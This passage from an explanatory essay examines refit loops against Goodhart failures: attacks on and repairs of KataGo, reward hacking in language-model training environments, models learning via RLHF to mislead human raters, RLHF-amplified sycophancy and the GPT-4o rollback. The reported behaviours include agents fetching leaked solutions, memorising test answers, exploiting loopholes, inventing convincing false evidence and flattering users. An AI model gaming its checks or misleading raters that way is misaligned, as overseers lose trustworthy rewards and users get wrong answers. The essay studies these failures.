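| June 2022 | None | 97% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% |

The attackers had different amounts and kinds of training, so the rise from 47 to 75 per cent doesn't mean that the repairs made KataGo worse. Each repair worked against the attacks it was meant for. In February 2024, the developer added positions from two of the team's attackers to the training data. One attacker's win rate then fell from 65 to 3 per cent, and the other's from 91 per cent to zero. But the team needed only 293 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) to turn an older attacker into one that beat the May 2024 network. The new attacker used a larger, more oblong ring.

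### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also ran their own loop, which devoted a much larger share of the training games to repairing the program. In each round, they trained the defender on games, 18 per cent of them against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then trained the attacker against the new defender. At 256 visits, each defender quickly learned to beat the latest attacker more than 95 per cent of the time. Later defenders kept beating the earlier attackers, probably because their training data still included games from all previous rounds.

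After nine rounds, the team tested the final defender against new attackers that had never played the earlier defenders. Two of these attackers used rings again. One won 81 per cent of its games at 512 visits, and the other won 91 per cent.

The repairs did help at high levels of search. At 4,096 visits, the same two attackers won only 4 and 5 per cent of games, compared with 97 per cent for the original attacker against the unrepaired program. But Tseng and colleagues had also trained a ninth-round attacker, which no defender had learned to beat. It won 59 per cent of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536.

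The repairs also weakened the program in ordinary play. The original KataGo won 66 per cent of its games against the final defender when both used equal search.

The count of nine rounds may overstate how much repair took place. The attackers in rounds five to eight trained only against defenders using 64 visits or fewer, and three of the four did poorly against the defenders they had trained to beat, so the next defenders had weak opponents to learn from.

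The new attacks exploited weaknesses that had existed before the repairs. The ninth-round attacker beat every earlier defender, and the attacker trained against the May 2024 network also beat older KataGo networks. Repair therefore seems to have removed some failures and left others in place, rather than creating new ones. This is better than moving a failure, but the program remains exploitable until repairs remove the remaining failures.

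### The cost of attack and repair

Tseng and colleagues report that the attacker with the 81 per cent win rate used less than 5 per cent of the final defender's training compute. That comparison depends heavily on what the defender's total includes:

| Training | GPU-days |
|---|---|
| KataGo's ordinary training, up to June 2022 | 21,681 |
| The original attacker | 2,223 |
| Nine rounds of repair | 282 |
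| Nine rounds of attack | 5,114 |
| New attacker that won 81% at 512 visits | 1,401 |
| New attacker that won 91% at 512 visits | 211, starting from the original attacker |

Producing the defender took 28,296 GPU-days in total, about three quarters of which went into ordinary training before any repair. Most of the remainder went into training attackers for the defender to face. Training the defender in the nine rounds took only 282 GPU-days, a fifth of the compute used for the new attacker. But someone who already had the original attacker could use just 211 more GPU-days to build one that won 91 per cent of games.

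Attacks also required more compute as the loop went on. The first-round attacker took 238 GPU-days to work up to a defender using 1,024 visits, while the ninth-round attacker took 1,005 GPU-days to reach one using 512. Part of the difference comes from a stricter rule in the ninth round, where the attacker had to win 90 per cent of games instead of 75 per cent before moving beyond 256 visits.

Overall, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as repairing the flaws they exploited. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully secure. At the loop's average of about 570 GPU-days per attack, a thousand attacks would take 26 times as much computing as KataGo's ordinary training. So a labelling loop can take a lot of computing even where the labels themselves take almost none, because it has to find the inputs that need labels.

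### Repairing reward checks

Developers also train language models on tasks that a program can check, such as writing software that must pass tests. Models sometimes earn the reward without doing the task properly, which is called *reward hacking*. Developers then repair the check or the training environment.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training groups of AI agents in 147 environments. Over the run, the team merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. These included fixes for technical failures that ended sessions early (in 49 repositories) and for wrong grades or broken tasks (in 34), so 305 is not a count of reward hacks. The most widespread fault that could lead to reward hacking was leaked reference answers, which affected 60 environments.

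Some repairs only led the agents to another shortcut. After the team removed one source of existing solutions from a set of programming tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions got solutions elsewhere. Those sessions had an average score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others.

In another environment, the check made small changes to its test programs to catch memorised answers. One agent's table of stored answers still worked on all 518 changed programs. After the team made deeper changes, the table failed on 98.6 per cent of the programs. Zarov and colleagues consider using new test programs for every attempt to be the complete fix, because no stored table can then contain the answers. More generally, they advise fixing the underlying property that allows an exploit rather than its symptom.

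In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when patching continues for much longer. A language model wrote plans for acting under simulated rules, and a simulator scored the plans. The rules were based on real regulations as they stood before their loopholes were closed. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a written patch to the model's instructions, and later plans that violated the patch earned no reward.

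The team ran this process for 100 rounds in five environments. The model kept finding loopholes throughout, although in most environments the highest scores came early. Many of the later, lower-scoring plans complied with the wording of the patches but still used the same underlying mechanism.

The growing number of loopholes is therefore not evidence of growing harm. The reward also depended on how a plan ranked among others from the same round, so exploiting a loophole could still be rewarded even if it achieved little. In a separate test on three environments, the model rediscovered 70 per cent of the known loopholes without any defence. Adding a KL penalty made only a marginal difference. The most effective defence, which made the model's sampling less random, reduced the figure to 57 per cent.

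These patches left the scoring rules unchanged. In the tomato example, this would be like keeping the straight line but banning the 200-gram dose. The grower would then choose 199 grams, where the line predicts 19.9 kilograms but the plant yields 2.1. If the grower banned one dose a year, it would take 100 years to get down to the best dose. A grower who instead refits a curve after the first bad result gets close to the best dose after one year. Liu and colleagues likewise conclude that exploitation continues unless a patch repairs the reward function.

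A simple rule can fix a failure that depends on one easily described action. An earlier attack on KataGo exploited the option to pass instead of placing a stone. A hard-coded rule, described on *Adversarial policies in Go*, stopped the attack by forbidding KataGo to pass while it still had legal moves outside its own territory. Nobody has found such a simple rule for the rings.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports more success with repeated repair. Before training, a separate agent searched the environments for exploits, and the team repaired what it found. The repaired environments repeatedly had further weaknesses, so the team continued until the agent could find no more. During training, the share of attempts with confirmed reward hacking stayed below 2 per cent.

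At about 25,000 attempts per training step, 2 per cent would still be 500 attempts, and the figure leaves out any hacking the grader missed. But the grader also set the reward for confirmed hacks to zero, so training did not reinforce them. This correction resembles a labelling loop more than a written patch does, because it acts directly on the optimiser's output. Xiaomi still expected the model to find new shortcuts as it changed, and kept auditing its behaviour throughout the run.

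### Attackers and ordinary optimisers

The Go experiments are only indirect evidence about extremal Goodhart. The attackers learned from the results of games, which an ordinary optimiser never has access to, so they could search for positions where KataGo's estimate was wrong. The attacks are therefore examples of what Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial Goodhart. Their success proves that the failures exist, but not that an ordinary search would find them.

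KataGo's training suggests that an ordinary search can miss such failures for a very long time. KataGo looked for winning moves against itself for 21,681 GPU-days, yet these rings rarely appeared in its games. A likely reason is that the same mistake makes one side overrate the ring and the other underrate an attack on it. Neither side has a reason to try the attack, so no game corrects the mistake. The engineer had the same problem with design B, and it is hard to avoid when both players share the same network.

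The training environments are closer to extremal Goodhart in one respect, because the models were trained only to earn a high reward. But many of the checks were handwritten programs, which the developers repaired by changing code or adding rules, so those cases provide little evidence about refitting a learned score to new labels. Wolf and colleagues' loop is better evidence on that point because it did refit a learned score.

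### Too many failures or too little generalisation

A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asked whether KataGo had one or two bugs that training could remove, or a huge number of errors that would always allow another attack. The answer depends on both how many failures there are and how many each repair removes.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a short summary of the Go experiments, KataGo's developer lists about ten ways ring positions can differ, such as the size of the ring and the state of the group inside it. Ten yes-or-no differences would give 1,024 kinds of ring. A program that learned the general lesson would need only one repair, but a program that learned a separate lesson for each kind would need 1,024, and nine rounds would cover less than 1 per cent of them.

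People generalize across the variants. Tseng and colleagues consider them about equally easy for a human, and say that a player who can beat one can almost certainly beat them all. So the number of variants does not stop a learner who has the right concept. KataGo's developer points out that ordinary fights between large groups also take a vast number of forms, but KataGo explores those reasonably well in its own games. It sees few rings, and what it learns from other fights does not carry over to them well enough.

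The KataGo repair of February 2024 is more direct evidence of narrow generalisation. The attacker with the larger ring won 35 per cent of games at 65,536 visits against the network from before that repair, and 56 per cent against the May 2024 network. The comparison is not entirely fair because the attacker had trained against the later network, but there is no sign that training on some rings protected KataGo against this one.

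The network's design does not seem to be the cause. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might therefore miss the shape of a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. A ring attacker still won 78 per cent of games against it at 65,536 visits. They add that a hybrid of the two designs, from *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), was more robust but still vulnerable.

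One attack did not use a ring, so even a perfect understanding of rings would not have prevented it. The attacker induced KataGo to give away two stones when a rule against repeating earlier positions prevented it from recapturing. KataGo's developer found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same whichever version of the rule applied. The version makes no difference in nearly all positions, so the network may have learned to ignore which one applies.

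Narrow generalisation therefore better explains why the ring attacks kept returning, but fixing it would not necessarily remove every other failure. This explanation also fits the language-model cases, where Liu and colleagues' patches often blocked a particular wording but not the mechanism. Using new test programs for each attempt would instead block a whole class of memorised answers.

There is also evidence that training against one attacker can generalise to other attacks. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports on a language model trained to resist harmful requests while a second model learned to attack it. The researchers then tried three other automated attack methods. The success rates of the two methods that write readable prompts fell from 45 to 7 per cent and from 49 to 10 per cent. The third method's rate fell proportionally less, from 62 to 25 per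 cent, possibly because the defence focused on readable prompts.

That is much broader protection than the Go defenders gained, but the test was probably easier. The three methods were ready-made, whereas Tseng and colleagues used hundreds of GPU-days to train new attackers against their finished defender. The Go defenders had also looked secure against every attacker from the earlier rounds.

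## When the labelling loop closes fast enough

Unlike the Go attackers, an ordinary optimiser reaches a proxy's mistakes only by following the proxy. A labelling loop may therefore keep up with the optimiser if new labels arrive before it has gone too far. Gao and colleagues derived a formula for how much refitting the proxy more often helps.

### How far to go between refits

For a single round of reinforcement learning, they had found that R = d(α − β log d), where R is the gain in true value and d is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose that the designer covers the same distance d in k equal rounds, and refits the proxy to fresh labels before each one. Each round covers d/k and adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total is

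R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, so each refitted proxy must be as good around the current model as the first was around the starting model. It also assumes that distances add up. Gao and colleagues based this second assumption on their own training runs, where KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

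The extra rounds add βd log k. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from four to eight, and the benefit is larger for a proxy with a higher β. Extra rounds don't reduce losses that show up in α, such as those from regressional Goodhart.

The peak follows from the slope of R, which is α − β − β log(d/k). It equals zero at

d = k · e^(α/β − 1),

so the peak moves out in proportion to the number of rounds. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the true value peaks at a distance of 2.7 with one round and 10.9 with four. The gain at the peak also grows in proportion to k, from 1.4 to 5.4.

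A designer who can keep collecting labels has to choose the distance covered per round, s = d/k. After k rounds, the total gain is k · s(α − β log s), which keeps growing with k as long as s is below e^(α/β), or 7.4 in the example. A step of 5 goes past the peak gain in each round but still gains about 1.0 per round. A step of 10 loses 1.5 per round, regardless of the number of rounds.

This limit is always e times the distance at which a single round peaks, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at that peak. If the true value peaks at 10 nats in the first round, the loop should still make progress with rounds of up to 74 nats, although rounds of 10 nats would gain the most each time.

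Gao and colleagues also found that language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. If that holds more widely, larger models don't need more frequent refits, but two model sizes are not much evidence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the true value as stopping earlier. A penalty can therefore keep a step short, but in these experiments it did not raise the true value reached at a given KL divergence.

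The formula cannot hold for very short steps. For a fixed distance, its predicted gain grows without limit as k increases, and Gao and colleagues warn that it must fail beyond some number of rounds. We can estimate a rough upper limit on that number because K nats can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations, which is √2 · d if the standard deviation is 1. In the example, the formula exceeds this cap when the steps are shorter than about 0.44, which means more than 25 rounds for a distance of 10.9.

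Experiments stop matching the formula much sooner. With constant coefficients, every round of the same length adds the same improvement, but the improvements Wolf and colleagues measured levelled off after about three rounds. Their reward models became more accurate from round to round, so the coefficients were not constant. In their most reliable version, distance also did not accumulate across rounds, because each round restarted from the original language model.

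The version that continued from the previous round did accumulate KL divergence, as the formula assumes, and it performed badly. This is expected from the step limit, since the first round had already run far past its peak. So the advice to keep steps short has better support than the prediction that gains grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Refits that overshoot

Frequent refitting may not be enough if each refit changes the optimiser's choices too much. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied models whose predictions affect the data they later learn from. In one example, a bank charges people a higher interest rate if it expects them to default, and the higher rate makes default more likely.

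Suppose that 10 per cent of borrowers would default at the normal interest rate, and that each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the real risk. The bank first predicts 10 per cent and sees 15. It refits, predicts 15 and sees 17.5, and with further refits the predictions approach 20 per cent. If each predicted point adds 1.2 points instead, the predictions go from 10 to 22, 36 and 54 per cent, and the gap between predicted and real risk widens with each refit.

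The general condition for convergence uses three numbers, renamed here because the originals clash with α and β above:

- S is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's parameters.
- m is the minimum curvature of the training loss, so a large m means that the data determine the best model firmly.
- L is the most that the slope of the loss can change for each unit of change in the parameters or the data.

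Refitting converges to a stable model if

S < m/L.

Each refit then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most r = SL/m. log(D/δ)/(1 − r) refits are enough to reduce a starting distance D to δ. For a hundredfold reduction, that is about 9 refits if r is 0.5, 46 if r is 0.9 and 460 if r is 0.99. In the bank example, r is 0.5 in the first case and 1.2 in the second.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that dropping any one of the conditions allows cases where refitting never converges. In one such case, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 whenever it predicts less. The refitted predictions then alternate between 1 and 0 forever. An optimiser that always takes the highest score can react the same way when two scores are nearly equal.

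A KL penalty makes that reaction milder. With the penalty weight of 1/η that Wu and colleagues use, a refit that changes each score by at most 0.1 changes each answer's probability by at most a factor of exp(0.2η). This factor is about 1.2 for η = 1 and about 22,000 for η = 50. When the penalty is weak (large η), even an accurate refit may therefore shift the language model to very different answers.

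With a finite number of labels per round, the theorem requires r to be below one half, and the number of labels needed each round grows like (1/Sδ)ⁿ for data with n variables. For ten variables and Sδ = 0.1, that is ten billion labels, ignoring constants. The theorem therefore explains why a loop might settle, but a developer can't use it to work out how many ratings to buy.

Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) later relaxed the condition in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*. They proved that reusing data from earlier rounds makes refitting converge for a broader class of problems, and they observed faster convergence in tests. Wolf and colleagues also found an advantage in pooling all their data, but Keskin and Zeevi's simulations showed that old observations can keep a wrong estimate from being corrected.

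*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) covers the case where some of the data do not respond to the model. If at least a share f of the data is unaffected in every round, S only has to be below m/((1 − f)L), so mixing in unaffected data can stabilise the loop. If half of the data in the second bank example come from borrowers who always pay the normal rate, the factor of 1.2 falls to 0.6 and the predictions settle at 25 per cent. But the borrowers whose interest depends on the prediction then default at a rate of 40 per cent and the others at 10 per cent, so a single prediction is wrong for both groups.

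A stable model may not produce a good result even when its predictions are right. In the first bank example, the prediction of 20 per cent is correct, but the interest the bank charges causes half of those defaults. Perdomo and colleagues proved only that the stable model is close to the best one when the model has a weak effect on the data.

### How few rounds can be enough

A designer can often manage with very few refits when the range of options is fixed. Suppose the designer has T trials to divide among a short list of options, and each trial can lose at most 1. After n trials of an option, the average of its labels is typically wrong by about 1/√n. Any option the designer still cannot rule out is then within roughly 1/√n of the best, so a batch of n′ further trials loses at most about n′/√n. The designer can keep that loss to √T by running at most √(Tn) trials in the next batch.

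With a million trials, the batches can have 1,000, 32,000, 178,000, 422,000 and 368,000 trials. Each loses at most about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, so the total loss is at most about half a per cent of the maximum. A trillion trials would need only six batches, because the number of batches grows like log log T, where T is the number of trials. Splitting the million trials into just two batches loses more. The best such split starts with a batch of about 10,000, and each batch can then lose 10,000.

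*Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Few Batches* (2021) proves a similar result for Bayesian optimisation. GP-UCB refits after every label, but the paper's method uses only about log log T batches and keeps total regret to roughly √(Tγ_T), where γ_T is the information gain from the GP-UCB theorem. The paper also proves a lower bound on the regret of any method restricted to a given number of batches, so a designer cannot always make up for too few batches by collecting more labels in each.

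In these results, the first batch already tests the whole range of options and later batches only narrow the search, so they don't conflict with the advice to take short steps. A language model in training, by contrast, keeps producing kinds of answer that no earlier batch contained. A tomato grower who can test doses from 0 to 200 grams in the first season may need only one or two more seasons, while a grower who increases the dose a little each year needs labels at every stage.

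### Late labels and low stakes

Labels may also arrive late, after the optimiser has made many more choices. Christiano's essay *low stakes alignment* gives a target for how much this delay should cost. Write c for the most that a single decision can cost, and w for the delay, counted in decisions, before the designer can use a model trained on the results. Over T decisions, the loop's total loss compared with a model that does what its designer wants should be at most of order

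c · w · √T.

The average loss per decision is then c · w/√T, which shrinks as the loop continues. It falls to 1 per cent of c after about 10,000 decisions when w = 1, and after 100 million when w = 100.

The loss need not depend that strongly on the delay. A designer could train w separate models and use them in turn, so that each model gets the label for its last decision before it makes the next. Each model makes T/w decisions and loses about c√(T/w), so the total loss is about c√(wT). With a delay of 100, the average loss per decision then falls to 1 per cent of c after 1 million decisions instead of 100 million.

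In both versions, the square root of T comes from theorems about convex losses. Neural networks do not have convex losses, but Christiano expects them to behave similarly, for heuristic reasons and because the experiments he knows of are consistent with that.

Christiano calls a situation *low-stakes* if any small number of decisions matters little, so that only average behaviour over long periods is important. The designer then doesn't have to foresee the inputs on which a proxy will fail. The system may behave badly when it reaches them, but retraining corrects it, and these bad periods do little harm in total. This would largely solve extremal Goodhart, as long as the labels are right and the AI system can't corrupt its own training or seize resources before it is next retrained.

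A guarantee that bad trials become rare is not enough if a single one can end the whole project. If each bad trial has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of surviving 100 of them is only 37 per cent. Faster refitting helps only by reducing how many bad trials happen before the correction.

Designers can sometimes limit the harm a trial could do by making it smaller, as when the grower tries 200 grams on a single plant. A company can release a new language model to a few users first. But a small trial only reveals failures that occur on a small scale. For example, a few users might find a flattering assistant pleasant, and a short test would not reveal the harm from relying on it for months.

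Christiano points out that low stakes don't remove all danger. Society could have so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. But if people cannot understand what an AI system is doing, each step could look harmless while the situation deteriorates. The labels would arrive on time but wouldn't reflect the problem.

Some consequences also take years to appear. Christiano starts from a perfect measure of how each decision affects everything that follows, but acknowledges that nobody can compute one. He suggests aiming to do as well as the ideal model, judged by what can reasonably be expected at the time. This shortens the delay, but the designer then relies on a judgement of the outcome instead of the outcome itself.

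As long as optimisation can make the labels themselves less reliable, it is hard to accept one reader's later comment on the essay that existing techniques were enough to declare the low-stakes problem solved.

### Raters who misjudge the new answers

The gold-model experiments left out any gap between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues give an example of such a gap from the 2017 experiments by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in which a robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. More ratings of the same video would have rewarded the same trick, but a view from another angle could have exposed it.

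Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this problem with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained language models with about 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Training raised the raters' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the outputs were hardly more correct.

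To measure how reliable the raters were, the team looked at tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task and training reward | Raters approve wrong output, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model made for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests the raters wrote. One such program passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests. The starting model's program passed 58.3 per cent, but raters could more easily see that it was wrong.

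A labelling loop depends on raters rejecting overrated answers. In the first row of the table, the share of wrong answers that raters reject falls from 59 per cent before training to 35 per cent after it. Adding raters can then make the labels less accurate. Suppose each rater independently approves each wrong answer with the probability in the table. Before training, a majority of three raters would approve 37 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 41 per cent for a single rater. After training, the majority would approve 72 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for a single rater. With 101 raters, the majority would approve about 3 per cent before training and nearly all of them after. Real answers differ in how convincing they are, so the change would be less extreme, but more labels can still produce confident mistakes after training.

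It is unclear how often ordinary training has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of them lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passages. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could respond only to how convincing an argument sounded.

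A rerun of one of the three settings used a newer language model, step-by-step reasoning and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and the true value no longer fell as the proxy score increased. When the passages were shortened again but the other changes were kept, the model learned little, but the true value still did not fall. So the original result depended on several details of the setup. The training process also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

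Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human raters or rerun the other two settings, and they do not dispute the general risk. The original raters did approve more wrong answers. The most reasonable reading is that optimisation can make raters less reliable when the reward contains little information about correctness, and that giving the reward model the relevant facts can prevent much of this. Wen and colleagues' control supports this reading, because models trained on correct labels instead became more accurate and misled raters far less often.

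Optimisation can also turn a mild bias in raters into a strong one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. It assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them as well as possible, which rules out a lack of data as a cause.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief in 30 per cent of its answers, and raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 62 per cent of the time. The reward model then scores agreeing answers 0.5 points higher. Optimisation multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5η), so with η = 5 the optimised model agrees 84 per cent of the time. If raters instead prefer the correction 62 per cent of the time, agreement falls to about 3 per cent. More comparisons only make the estimate of the 0.5-point difference more precise.

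Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. As n increased, best-of-n made the language model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

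On most of the questions that Shapira and colleagues tested, the reward models already favoured correcting the user's mistake, and comparisons from raters who have checked the facts could extend this to more questions. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because comparisons cannot fully express what people value. Its argument is stronger against collecting more comparisons from people who share the user's mistake.

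Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person may hold the false belief the answer endorses. They propose penalising agreement with false beliefs just enough to stop agreement from increasing. This requires a detector for such agreement, which would in effect be another proxy, and they warn that optimisation could exploit its errors.

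The April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from the users who had written the prompts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this reward and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

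OpenAI's offline tests and comparison tests with users generally looked good. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' positive reactions over the testers' doubts and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. The testers' comments were few and imprecise, but they were more informative than the much larger number of clicks.

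OpenAI's correction was quick by ordinary standards, but ChatGPT had so many users that even a two-day delay covered a very large number of decisions. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The full reversal took about another 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Even if each of them used it only once a week, the new version took part in well over 100 million conversations before the first fix.

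A labelling loop can thus fail in several ways that call for different remedies:

| Condition | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The optimiser moves only a short distance between refits | Each round loses more true value than it gains |
| A refit changes the optimiser's choices only moderately | The loop swings between different mistakes |
| The tests include every option that might be best | The loop settles on an inferior option |
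| A label also corrects similar inputs | New variants of the same failure keep appearing, as in Go |
| Few decisions happen before the labels take effect | Small losses add up to a large one |
| Bad trials are survivable | One failure ends the process before any correction |
| Labels are right on the optimiser's new outputs | Refitting reinforces the mistake |
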